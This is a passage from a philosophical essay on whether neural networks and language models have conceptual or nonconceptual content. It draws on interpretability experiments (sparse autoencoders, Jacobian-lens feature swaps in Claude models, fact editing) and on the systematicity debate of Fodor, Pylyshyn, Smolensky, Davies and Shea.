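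Researchers have since extended the method to commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answers "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when they substituted internal features associated with California for those associated with Texas.

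Such results meet the demand that the network itself, and not only the engineer, use the information. They don't by themselves answer Ramsey's or Hutto and Myin's objections, because changing the state of any relay changes its effects. If we moved the hidden vector for the digit on the envelope from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.8), the output would presumably change to 7, which would show that the network's answer depends on the vector's position. To conclude that the original position was wrong, we also need a standard of correctness, and the most plausible source is the function that training gave the network.

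## Whose concepts count: the researcher's or the network's

Suppose training did give the digit classifier a standard of correctness, and one of its hidden vectors represents the bar across a 7. A researcher who works this out will label the vector "bar". The researcher has the concept of a bar, but whether the vector's content is nonconceptual depends on which concepts the classifier has.

### How researchers find features

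Researchers once mainly tried to label single units. This often fails because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, discusses one such unit in an image network. In the images that researchers generated to activate it most strongly, people may see cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

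The superposition hypothesis would explain such units. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction among the activation vectors. Suppose a layer has only two units but must represent stripes, fur and wheels. It could use the directions (1, 0) for stripes, (−0.5, 0.87) for fur and (−0.5, −0.87) for wheels, which are 120 degrees apart. We can then calculate how active a feature is by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the results, and treating a negative total as 0.

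| The image shows | Activation vector | Reading for stripes | Reading for fur | Reading for wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes and fur | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit has a sensible label of its own. The readings are right when one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are, so the arrangement works only if few features are active at a time.

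In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. It converts each activation vector into the activities of a larger number of units, and then reconstructs the vector from those activities. Its training reduces

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the activities,

where λ is a number the researchers choose. The second term pushes the autoencoder to account for each vector with as little activity as possible. Suppose it has three units, with the directions above, and λ is 0.1. It can reconstruct (0.5, 0.87) exactly by setting stripes and fur to 1, at a loss of 0.2. With a fourth unit whose direction is (0.5, 0.87), it could set that unit alone to 1 and halve the loss. So if striped fur is common in the images, a larger autoencoder will tend to find a separate feature for it, although the original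 network hasn't changed. The number of features one finds therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

The researchers must then name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most or by having another model describe those inputs. If tigers were the only things with striped fur in the images, the researchers could not tell from those inputs whether to name a feature "striped fur" or "tiger". Freiesleben raises a similar problem for a method that finds a direction from labelled examples. If the basketballs are the only orange objects among the examples, a direction labelled "basketball" may be a direction for orange.

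### A direction labelled "France"

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that starts from the labels. Their Jacobian lens assigns each token in a language model's vocabulary a direction in each layer, as follows:

1. Calculate how a tiny change to an activation vector in that layer would change the vectors in the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones.
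2. Average the result over many positions in a thousand texts, to remove what is peculiar to any one context.
3. Combine this average with the model's own procedure for turning final vectors into scores for tokens. This gives a direction that raises the score of each token.

The direction for "France" is constructed so that strengthening it tends to make the model say "France". To find out whether the model also uses this direction when working out something else, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several sentences to complete about France, such as one about its capital and one about its language. They then swapped the activity along the directions for "France" and "China", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, a vector with 3 units of activity along the first direction and 0.2 along the second would now have 0.2 and 3. The same swap made the model give China's capital,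 language and continent, which would not have happened if the direction only triggered the word "France".

The exchange worked better with countries than it did overall. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the right new answer came first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the exchange's strength. The exchange worked poorly with number words. In most of the failures, the original direction had been only weakly active, so the model may have been relying on a direction without that label.

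*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests such labels in 19 language models by strengthening the directions for 300 words about halfway through each model. In 18 of the models, strengthening a word's direction made that word the top choice out of 1,500 candidates for at least 92 per cent of the words. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was only 52 per cent at that depth, but it rose to 98.7 per cent in a later layer. The labels therefore reliably indicate what the directions make a model say. This is weaker evidence about what the directions represent, because the method defines them by their effects on words.

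The labels are also far from complete. Gurnee and colleagues define a vector's J-space component as the part that a small number of these directions can account for, and this component never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and even in later layers the researchers sometimes could not make sense of the top-ranked words. The basic lens has no single direction for "prompt injection" because the phrase is more than one token long. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show whether or how the model relates them.

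### What a label shows

Better methods may remove some of these limits, but even a perfect label would leave the main question open. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing registers zero-crossings, places where a measure of change in brightness changes sign. These help the visual system find edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the average perceiver doesn't have the concept of a zero-crossing. More evidence for Marr's theory would strengthen the case for describing her visual states in terms of zero-crossings, but she still wouldn't have the concept.

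Evidence that a direction in a network responds to curves, and that the network uses that direction, supports the label "curve". It doesn't show whether the network has the concept of a curve.

A missing label also doesn't show that a concept is missing. Freiesleben argues that we can't conclude that a network has learned the same concepts as people just because it can classify videos or write text. Researchers sometimes draw this conclusion because people rely on concepts for these tasks. But success at telling sweaters from shoes, for example, doesn't show whether a network uses their shape, laces and pleats, a texture typical of sweaters that people don't rely on, or a background that happens to appear with sweaters in the training images.

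He thinks the evidence points to a mixture. Engineers regularly reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of its original data. But adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks use patterns that people don't, and that these patterns reliably predict the right answer in natural images. If such a pattern counts as a concept, the network has a concept that the researcher may lack.

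Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a human concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must remove or change what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. Labelled single units did poorly on both. David Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the regions of an image that activated a unit with the regions that people had marked as showing a concept, such as an airplane. They divided the overlap by the total area the two covered. The best examples they presented reached only 30 per cent, and 4 per cent was enough for a unit to receive a label. One network had 37 units for "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units lowered performance on a class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

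The direction for "France" does much better on the second condition, which suggests that Freiesleben was right to doubt single units and that directions are more promising candidates. But the newer results don't show that networks *must* learn human concepts. A lens that starts from human words can't reveal a concept that has no word. A language model also learns from text that people wrote using human concepts, whereas an image classifier learns from pixels and labels, so its training does less to encourage learning those concepts.

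### Who is the bearer?

One could attribute a hidden state to a layer, to the whole network, or to a larger system that includes the network. When a person sees a tree, the person has the experience. When her early visual system registers a zero-crossing, one could attribute that state to the visual system. It is more informative to ask whether the state's content depends on the *person's* concepts, because an early visual system has no concepts, so any content it has is nonconceptual for the same reason that a thermometer's is.

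The same objection applies to treating a layer as the bearer. Shea's theory also gives us a reason to choose the whole network. On that theory, a hidden vector has content because it helps a system perform a task. No layer of the digit classifier labels digits by itself, so the relevant system is the network. We should then look for concepts anywhere in the network, including layers far from the vector in question.

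For a language model, even the whole network may be too small a unit to assess for concepts. A model in use reads the text it has already written, and it may also keep notes, search for information or run a calculator. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was likely to say next. This hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They think the written steps replaced results the model would otherwise have had to hold in its activations. A system that can write may therefore be able to exercise a concept in a chain of reasoning that the network cannot complete in a single pass.

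However, giving a model tools doesn't automatically give it concepts. We don't credit a person with every concept in the library just because she has a library card. She acquires a concept when she can use it, and it seems reasonable to require the same of a model that can look up "zero-crossing" in an encyclopedia.

Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, gives a different reason to favour the larger system. He discusses Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them, and argues that if the symbols can acquire meaning at all, the whole system and its causal relations with the outside world must be involved. His argument is about content rather than concepts, but if explaining why a state has content requires the whole system, it would be odd to consider only part of that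 system when asking whose concepts matter.

The same vector's content can count as conceptual or nonconceptual depending on whether one takes the network or the layer as the bearer of that content. For example, a vector that registers the length of a line of text may belong to a layer that has no concepts, within a network that has a concept of length. Its content seems obviously nonconceptual only if one takes the layer as the bearer.

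### Content in a system with no concepts

The digit classifier may have no concepts even if we take the whole network as the bearer. The autonomy thesis implies that it could still have nonconceptual content. Peacocke argued against the thesis in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature's states have genuinely spatial content only if it grasps its surroundings in a minimally objective way.
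2. To do that, it must be able to use those states to build up and update an integrated representation of the layout around it, and so to identify the same place again.
3. This involves representing its own changing position as well as the layout.
4. A creature cannot represent its own position in this way without at least a rudimentary first-person concept, the concept one expresses with "I".

So a creature with no concepts at all has no states with spatial content.

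Bermúdez challenged the last step in 1994. As an animal walks, the changes in what it sees carry information about where it is and how it is moving. The animal can use this information to find its way without a concept of itself, and Bermúdez says it has a nonconceptual point of view. Peacocke was not convinced at first, but by 2002 he agreed that the capacities he had described don't require a first-person concept, and accepted the autonomy thesis.

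If Peacocke's original argument was right, the classifier's hidden vector doesn't represent a bar across a 7, because a bar is a spatial arrangement and the classifier has no concepts. Anyone who accepts Shea's account of the classifier therefore has to reject the argument or limit its scope.

Between 1992 and 2002, Peacocke gave up the claim that keeping track of one's position takes a concept, but he still required that a creature be able to keep track of it. The classifier still fails this requirement because it receives one image at a time, doesn't move and keeps no record of its surroundings. Chrisley and Holland's navigational network comes closer to meeting it. The network's location code changes as the agent moves, and on some routes the network learned to treat different visits to a cell as visits to the same place. Its lack of a concept of itself would have counted against it under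 Peacocke's 1992 view, but not under his 2002 view.

One could reply that Peacocke's conditions were never meant for such cases, because a bar in an image isn't a place in a creature's surroundings. But then his argument has no bearing on the classifier, either before or after he changed his mind. The autonomy thesis is only that a system without concepts *can* have nonconceptual content. If we add Shea's conditions for content, the classifier represents the bar without having the concept, whereas if we add Peacocke's, it represents nothing spatial.

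### Insulation from the rest of the mind

Another approach looks at how a state is connected to a thinker's beliefs, rather than at which concepts she has. Stephen Stich (1978) called states that contribute to beliefs without being beliefs "subdoxastic", and a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar is an example. Suppose she believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then her textbook is wrong. Her language system may use that rule whenever she speaks, but she won't conclude that the textbook is wrong, because she can't use the rule as a premise. Her belief that the earth revolves around the sun is usually unconscious too, but she can reason from it whenever it becomes relevant.

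In 2006 Athanassios Raftopoulos and Müller proposed that content is nonconceptual if and only if it comes from cognitively impenetrable processing, which is processing that the person's beliefs and concepts cannot influence. The idea draws on Jerry Fodor's theory of perceptual modules, which Müller had defended in his earlier paper. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The visual module uses information from the senses and its own resources, but not what the viewer knows.

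Tye's treatment of ambiguous figures counts against the claim that nonconceptual content must be insulated from concepts. Some drawings look like either a vase or two faces, and a viewer's concept of a vase may help her see the vase. But someone without the concept could have the same experience from a different cause, so its content can be nonconceptual even if the viewer's concepts helped cause it. Fiona Macpherson makes a similar point about experiments in which people adjusted the colour of a banana on a screen until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, apparently because their knowledge of bananas made a truly grey one look yellowish. Someone who has never heard of bananas could still experience that shade of yellow.

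Insulation may not be *sufficient* for nonconceptual content either. According to Müller, Fodor suggested that the visual module sorts objects into basic categories such as dogs, and Hilary Putnam took him to mean that its output could be a statement like "That is a dog". If so, the module's output would be conceptual even though the module is insulated from the person's beliefs. Toribio argued in 2014 that the criterion fails even for early vision, the case Raftopoulos and Müller designed it for. Raftopoulos has since published possible replies.

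Applying the criterion to networks raises a further problem. In a purely feedforward network, activity passes only from each layer to the next, so whatever the digit classifier computes in its output layer can't influence how its hidden layer responds to the same image. The direction of the connections makes the hidden states completely impenetrable, whether the later layers contain a concept of every digit or no concepts at all. When psychologists find that a person's visual processing is impenetrable, they learn something because the person has beliefs that could have influenced it, whereas the classifier has no beliefs.

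Later layers do influence earlier ones during training, because backpropagation adjusts the early weights in response to errors at the output. But this changes how the network will respond in future, not how it processes the present image. In a language model, later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a single pass, but each word the model produces goes back in at the first layer on the next pass. So the early layers are impenetrable if the bearer is a single pass through the network, but not if the bearer is a system that takes its own output as input.

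### Tacit knowledge in language models

If a language model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it may have stored each such sentence separately or it may be relying on something that they share. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, approaches this question with a theory of tacit knowledge by the philosopher Martin Davies. On Davies's theory, a system tacitly knows a rule or fact if the rule isn't written down anywhere in the system but corresponds to a cause of what it does. He set three conditions:

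- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- A single part of the processing is responsible for all the responses that fit the same pattern, such as every answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris.
- The inputs that call for this part share some property inside the network, which brings the part into play.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representation could not meet the last condition, because the pattern for a word varies with its context. For example, a network's pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding weakens the condition so that the patterns only have to be close together. Closeness alone is doubtful evidence, since Chrisley and Holland found nearby codes that functioned differently. But Budding also appeals to experiments in which researchers changed the network.

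In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the part of a language model that seemed to connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris, so that it connected the tower with Berlin instead. The model still gave the new location when they reworded the sentence, and its output also put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had stored every sentence separately, changing one would not have changed the others. Budding regards this as convincing but preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

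Tacit knowledge is not necessarily nonconceptual. A speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without the concepts needed to state it, as Budding notes, but Davies's conditions don't rule out that a system has those concepts, nor do they require researchers to be able to label the part responsible. A speaker's rule of grammar differs from her beliefs in that she uses it for little besides producing and understanding sentences, whereas she can use a belief for many purposes. The altered fact about the Eiffel Tower affected an answer about walking through Berlin as well as statements of where the tower is, so in this respect it is more like a belief than a rule of grammar.

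### What a language model can put into words

A language model can have the same information in an insulated form and in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages whose lines were of similar length. When they asked the model to continue one passage, it broke its lines at about the right place. No number words were active in the J-space, and an intervention that would have turned any number in the forties into one in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When they asked how long the lines were, number words became active and the model answered "46". The same intervention changed this answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the intervention changed the answer from "F" to "S".

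A passage in Spanish gave a similar result. After the directions for "Spanish" and "French" were swapped, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. In these cases insulation is a discovery, because the model has the information in another form that could have guided its behaviour but didn't. More generally, Anthropic writes in a summary of the research that Claude could still interact normally when prevented from using its J-space, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

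One might therefore propose that a language model's concepts are just the ones it can put into words. This proposal has some support, because the model also uses the directions that lead to verbal reports for many different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues derived vectors for concepts from the model's activations just before it responded to requests like "Tell me about lightning", and split each vector into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variation. Yet swapping it for another concept's J-space component put the word for that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent. This result does not establish whether the directions also recombine as concepts do.

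But the proposal doesn't distinguish having a concept from exercising it. No number words were active while the model was breaking lines, but they appeared when someone asked about length. It is better to say that the model already had the concept of forty-six and didn't exercise it in breaking lines than to say that the question gave it the concept. If so, the state that guided the line breaks is nonconceptual on the version of the state view that concerns exercising concepts. To apply the version that concerns possessing them, we would have to know whether a model *without* number concepts could be in the same state, which we can't learn from an experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

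The lens also doesn't capture everything the model can say, let alone everything it has concepts for. The poor results for number words may mean that the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or that it represents them within it in directions that don't match the words. Unless concepts require language, an animal that can't say anything may still have some.

How strongly the ability to use a word shows that a thinker has the concept depends on the standard for having a concept. On the most lenient view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a thinker has the concept of a thing if she can tell such things from others. By that standard, breaking lines at the right place may show a concept of length without any use of words. On the most demanding view, she must be able to justify and defend her judgement that something falls under the concept. Producing the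 right word would then not be enough, although a language model can attempt the justification.

Bermúdez and Cahen (2022) use nonconceptual content to explain why people who know how to ride a bicycle can't put that knowledge into words. Even if they are right, being unable to put something into words doesn't show that its content is nonconceptual, because someone can have a concept and lack a word for it. So we can't conclude that Sonnet 4.5 represents the length of a line nonconceptually just because no number word is active when it breaks the line.

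## Whether networks possess concepts: the test of recombination

Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the evidence for interpreting the feature this way. It becomes active when a text mentions the bridge in any of many languages or calls it "the coloured bridge in SF", and when the model receives a picture of it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activate it only weakly. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept returning to the bridge, and even named it when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's. Whether the model therefore has a concept of the bridge depends on how much having a concept requires.

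### Four demands

The most lenient requirement for having the concept F is that a thinker can tell Fs from other things. A stricter one is that she treats very different appearances of F as appearances of the same thing. Many philosophers also require that she can use her representation of F in many different thoughts, as Evans's generality constraint does. The most demanding view adds that she must be able to give reasons for judging that something is F.

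Imagine a simpler network with a feature that, much like Claude's, responds to the bridge in words and pictures. The network can't combine this feature with its features for colours, lengths or builders, and it can't justify anything.

| Having a concept of the bridge requires | Does the network meet the demand? | Content of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the bridge from other things | Yes | Conceptual |
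| Unifying its varied appearances | Yes | Conceptual |
| Using the representation in many different thoughts | No | Nonconceptual |
| Giving reasons for judging that something is the bridge | No | Nonconceptual |

Nothing in the network changes from one row to the next.

Meeting a stronger demand doesn't always mean meeting the weaker ones. A text-only model might use "vermilion" correctly in any number of sentences but be unable to pick out a vermilion paint chip. The demand for reasons is also hard to apply to language models, because they can nearly always produce a justification. If the justification is unconnected to what led to the judgement, it shows only that the model can write about reasons.

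Most of the debate about networks has concerned recombination. It is the requirement on which symbolic programs seemed to have a clear advantage, and experiments can test whether networks meet it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used this fact, which they call the systematicity of thought, to argue against connectionist theories of mind. They compare it with the way people know their native language. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. The argument runs roughly as follows:

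1. The ability to think that John loves the girl is intrinsically connected with the ability to think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the mental representations of the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes about the same meaning to both.
3. Representations in connectionist networks do not have parts of this kind.
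4. So the mind, at the level at which it represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

Suppose a system has ten names and five verbs like "loves". It can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts, counting those in which someone loves himself. A symbolic system needs only fifteen symbols and a rule for arranging them, but a network with one unit for each thought needs 500 units, and it could have 499 of them and lack the last.

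If a network has one unit for each ingredient of a thought, activating the units for John, loving and the girl represents who is involved but not who loves whom. Separate units for John-as-lover and the girl-as-beloved could represent this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the unit for John-as-lover then has no more connection with one for John-as-beloved than with any other unit. So a network could have the units for the thought that John loves the girl but lack those for the thought that the girl loves John.

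They extend the argument to animals, and would bet that few could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square. They also extend it to inference. We don't find people who can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", although one could easily build a network that makes the first inference but not the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbolic system, just as a digital computer manipulates symbols even though it consists of elements that switch on above a threshold. Their argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no recombinable parts, the network cannot explain systematicity. If they do have such parts, and the network's processing depends on them, then the network is only another way of building a symbolic machine and provides no new theory of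 thought.

Connectionists who hoped to replace the symbolic theory had reason to dislike both options. But the second option would support the view that networks possess concepts, because a network that implements recombinable symbols has states that could satisfy the generality constraint, whatever its individual units represent. If Evans is right about concepts, a network without such symbols has at most states with nonconceptual content.

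### Unsystematic thoughts

Some philosophers reply that systematicity needs no psychological explanation, because nothing unsystematic would count as thought. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, answers by introducing "pseudothoughts". A pseudothought that Mary loves John is exactly like the thought that Mary loves John, except that whoever has it cannot think that John loves Mary. We would still have to explain why people have so many thoughts and never have pseudothoughts. Pseudothoughts are a real possibility for a network, and their content, if they had any, would be a good candidate for nonconceptual content.

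Systematic behaviour is also possible without reusable parts. Lormand imagines an insect with just four "thoughts": that warm food is near, that cold food is near, that warm water is near and that cold water is near. Evolution could have supplied a separate unit for each. The insect would satisfy only the weak form of the generality constraint. Such an evolutionary explanation is implausible for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from person to person.

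Lormand thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument succeeds against networks in which every representation is a single unit, but they extend it to distributed representations in only one sentence of a footnote. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations. Whether these attempts escape the dilemma depends on what counts as a part of a distributed representation.

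### Smolensky's coffee

Smolensky's answer was that distributed representations do have parts, but that the parts vary with their context. To find the network's representation of coffee, he suggested taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee. Doing the same with a can of coffee gives a different result. Here is a simplified version, in which each row is one unit's contribution to the pattern:

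| Unit responds to | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Difference | Can with coffee | Can without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Porcelain surface | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metal surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
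| Brown grains touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two "coffee" patterns share only the burnt smell. Their cosine similarity is 1/√(3 × 2), or about 0.41, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that these patterns share nothing. Smolensky said such patterns have a family resemblance, with no single core that they all share.

Such constituents looked nonconceptual because a thinker is supposed to be able to use the same concept of coffee in a thought about a cup and a thought about a can. In this network, no coffee pattern stays the same across the two. The pattern left over from the cup also represents porcelain, so it couldn't simply be added to the pattern for a can.

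Fodor and Pylyshyn object that similarity in meaning is too weak to support reasoning. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meaning differed slightly between the premises, one would need to explain what sort of similarity guarantees the conclusion. It isn't enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about how turtles compare with Ferraris.

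However, the objection assumes that different patterns must have different meanings. The word "coffee" looks different in different people's handwriting and still means coffee. The patterns are vehicles, and two vehicles can have the same content if the network uses them in the same way. Chrisley and Holland found that codes at some distance from each other in their navigational network could have nearly the same effects. So the table alone doesn't show that the network lacks a concept of coffee; one would also have to find out whether the patterns have similar effects on later processing.

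Smolensky also developed a method that gives a network structured representations directly. Each participant and each role has a vector. To bind a participant to a role, one multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, and one then adds the results for all the participants. Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of beloved is (0, 1). Then, with rows for participants and columns for roles:

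- "John loves Mary" is the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- "Mary loves John" is the grid with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Multiplying either grid by the vector for the lover role recovers the lover. The result is (1, 0), which is John, for the first grid and (0, 1), which is Mary, for the second. When the vectors have several nonzero entries, no single unit stands for John or for a role, but the same multiplication still recovers the lover.

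Defenders of this method say that it accounts for systematicity without symbols that are literally parts of larger symbols. Lormand argues that such models do use syntactically structured representations, and so implement a language of thought. This disagreement matters less for whether networks possess concepts, because the vector for John makes the same contribution to both thoughts, and the generality constraint does not require that contribution to be a separate physical piece.

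### Davies on inference

Someone who thinks that Bruce is a bachelor will normally be ready to conclude that Bruce is unmarried. If she weren't ready to make the same inference about every person she could think about, we might doubt that she had the concept of a bachelor. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Martin Davies uses this connection between concepts and inference to argue that connectionism at least appears to conflict with our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers.

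Davies holds that a thinker has a concept only if the inferences she draws with it have a common cause. A system could make all the right inferences without one, using one mechanism to get from "Bruce is a bachelor" to "Bruce is unmarried", a second for Nigel, and so on for everyone it can represent. But we don't think of a person who has the concept as having a long list of unrelated habits. Her processing is causally systematic, in the sense that her inferences have a common cause. As in Davies's account of tacit knowledge, the vehicles of her thoughts about bachelors must then share a property that activates this cause. A property that vehicles share because of what they mean, and that determines how the system processes them, is very like the form of a word. Davies concludes that having concepts requires a language of thought.

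If having concepts requires a structure that connectionist networks lack, and people turn out to be connectionist networks, then people don't have concepts as we ordinarily understand them. Davies discusses this as a possible consequence, though it is hard to accept. One could instead conclude that the requirement is too strong, or that networks can meet it.

The last option has become more attractive. The shared property could be closeness, as in Budding's weaker version of the condition, or a direction among activation vectors. If every pattern for a bachelor has a large component along one direction, and later layers respond to that component in the same way whoever the bachelor is, the inferences have a common cause even though the patterns differ in other respects. Finding out whether a network works this way requires experiments that change its activations, because its answers alone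 can't distinguish one mechanism from a long list.

### Shea on two kinds of computation

A network that passes Davies's test for bachelors might still treat every concept differently. Shea (2021) draws a distinction in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* that helps describe this possibility. He calls a processing step faithful to content if its outputs are true, or likely to be true, when its inputs are true. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents at its input and output.

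Someone might move directly from thinking that Fido is a dog to thinking that Fido barks. This step usually works, but only because dogs bark, and it doesn't help her draw conclusions about parrots. She might instead reason that all sparrows fly, that Abe is a sparrow, and that Abe therefore flies. This inference is non-content-specific because it works the same way when sparrows are replaced with meerkats and flying with being skittish.

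Shea argues that human concepts connect the two kinds of computation because the same representation takes part in both. Someone who sees a particular arrangement of shapes and textures and thinks "that's a cat" is taking a content-specific step. She can then use the same concept in an argument whose form has nothing to do with cats.

Most steps in a basic image classifier are content-specific. We can infer almost nothing about which images the network should label "cherry" from which ones it should label "train", so training gives it a large collection of separate dispositions. Every unit follows the same rule for adding up its inputs, but Shea's distinction applies at a higher level, to the patterns of activation that carry the relevant contents. Even a filter that a convolutional network applies across the whole image can be content-specific, since it may respond very differently to different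 patterns of edges.

The differentiable neural computer, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds a memory store to a network and uses the same procedure to compare the current situation with each stored one, whatever the situations are. Shea reports that a later system using this design learned to identify which item played a given role in a story, even when the right answer went against correlations in its training data. He also cites evidence that some parts of transformers specialise in relatively general operations, such as attending to the object of a sentence.

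Shea's distinction concerns how a system processes its representations. A system can have representations with recombinable parts and still process them only in content-specific ways. For example, it might form both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" but have to learn separately what follows from each. On the grades of concept possession, such a system would pass a simple test of recombination but have little of what makes human concepts useful.

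### Recombination in experiments

Early tests gave Fodor and Pylyshyn considerable support. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" became two steps of walking. After training on a random selection of commands, the networks did almost perfectly on new ones. But when the training included "jump" only on its own, the networks almost never carried out commands such as "jump twice", even though they had learned to apply "twice" to the other verbs they had seen it with.

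Transformers have since done much better. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained one on short programs that assign numbers to variables, or assign one variable to another. Suppose a program contains the lines *a* = 5, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, mixed with irrelevant lines. To give the value of *c*, the network has to follow the chain back to 5. The chains had up to four steps.

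The network went through three phases: it guessed among numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains accurately. By intervening on its activations, the researchers found that it used them as an addressable memory and that certain attention mechanisms carried information from one line to another, though nobody had built variables into its architecture. The middle phase shows that checking only a network's answers can mislead, since a shortcut can get many of them right. The account of the final mechanism is the kind of explanation that the strong form of the generality constraint requires. But the network was trained only for this task, and its "thoughts" consist of variable names and numbers.

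Results are less tidy for language models trained on ordinary text. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied nine of them in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). A model might read that Ann loves pie, along with similar statements about other people, and then be asked who loves pie. Earlier research had suggested that models match people to foods by their position in the list, so if pie is the second food, the model retrieves the second person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this mechanism becomes unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists. The models compensate with two others, one that uses the food itself to find the person and one that points directly to the person. A description combining all three matched the models' predictions with 95 per cent agreement.

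So the models do keep track of who loves what, but no single mechanism does this equally well for every combination. A defender of Davies's standard could say that these models only partly meet it. But it would be hasty to conclude that they lack the concepts of Ann and pie. People also lose track of the middle of a long list, and nobody concludes that they lack concepts of the items on it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves rely on this kind of reply. Few people can understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limits on memory and attention, and point out that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. The same reply may apply to a language model that makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its reasoning. In both cases the reply needs independent support, because otherwise it could excuse any failure. It is convincing if, once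 the limit is removed, the system succeeds by the same mechanism rather than by some other route.

Some failures bear more on how a model stores facts than on whether it can combine representations. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent just 33 per cent of the time. A model can usually answer in both directions when the relevant sentence is in front of it, so it can represent the fact either way, even though its answers from memory resemble those of someone relying on a phrase book. In training, it seems to have learned a content-specific step from one name to the other.

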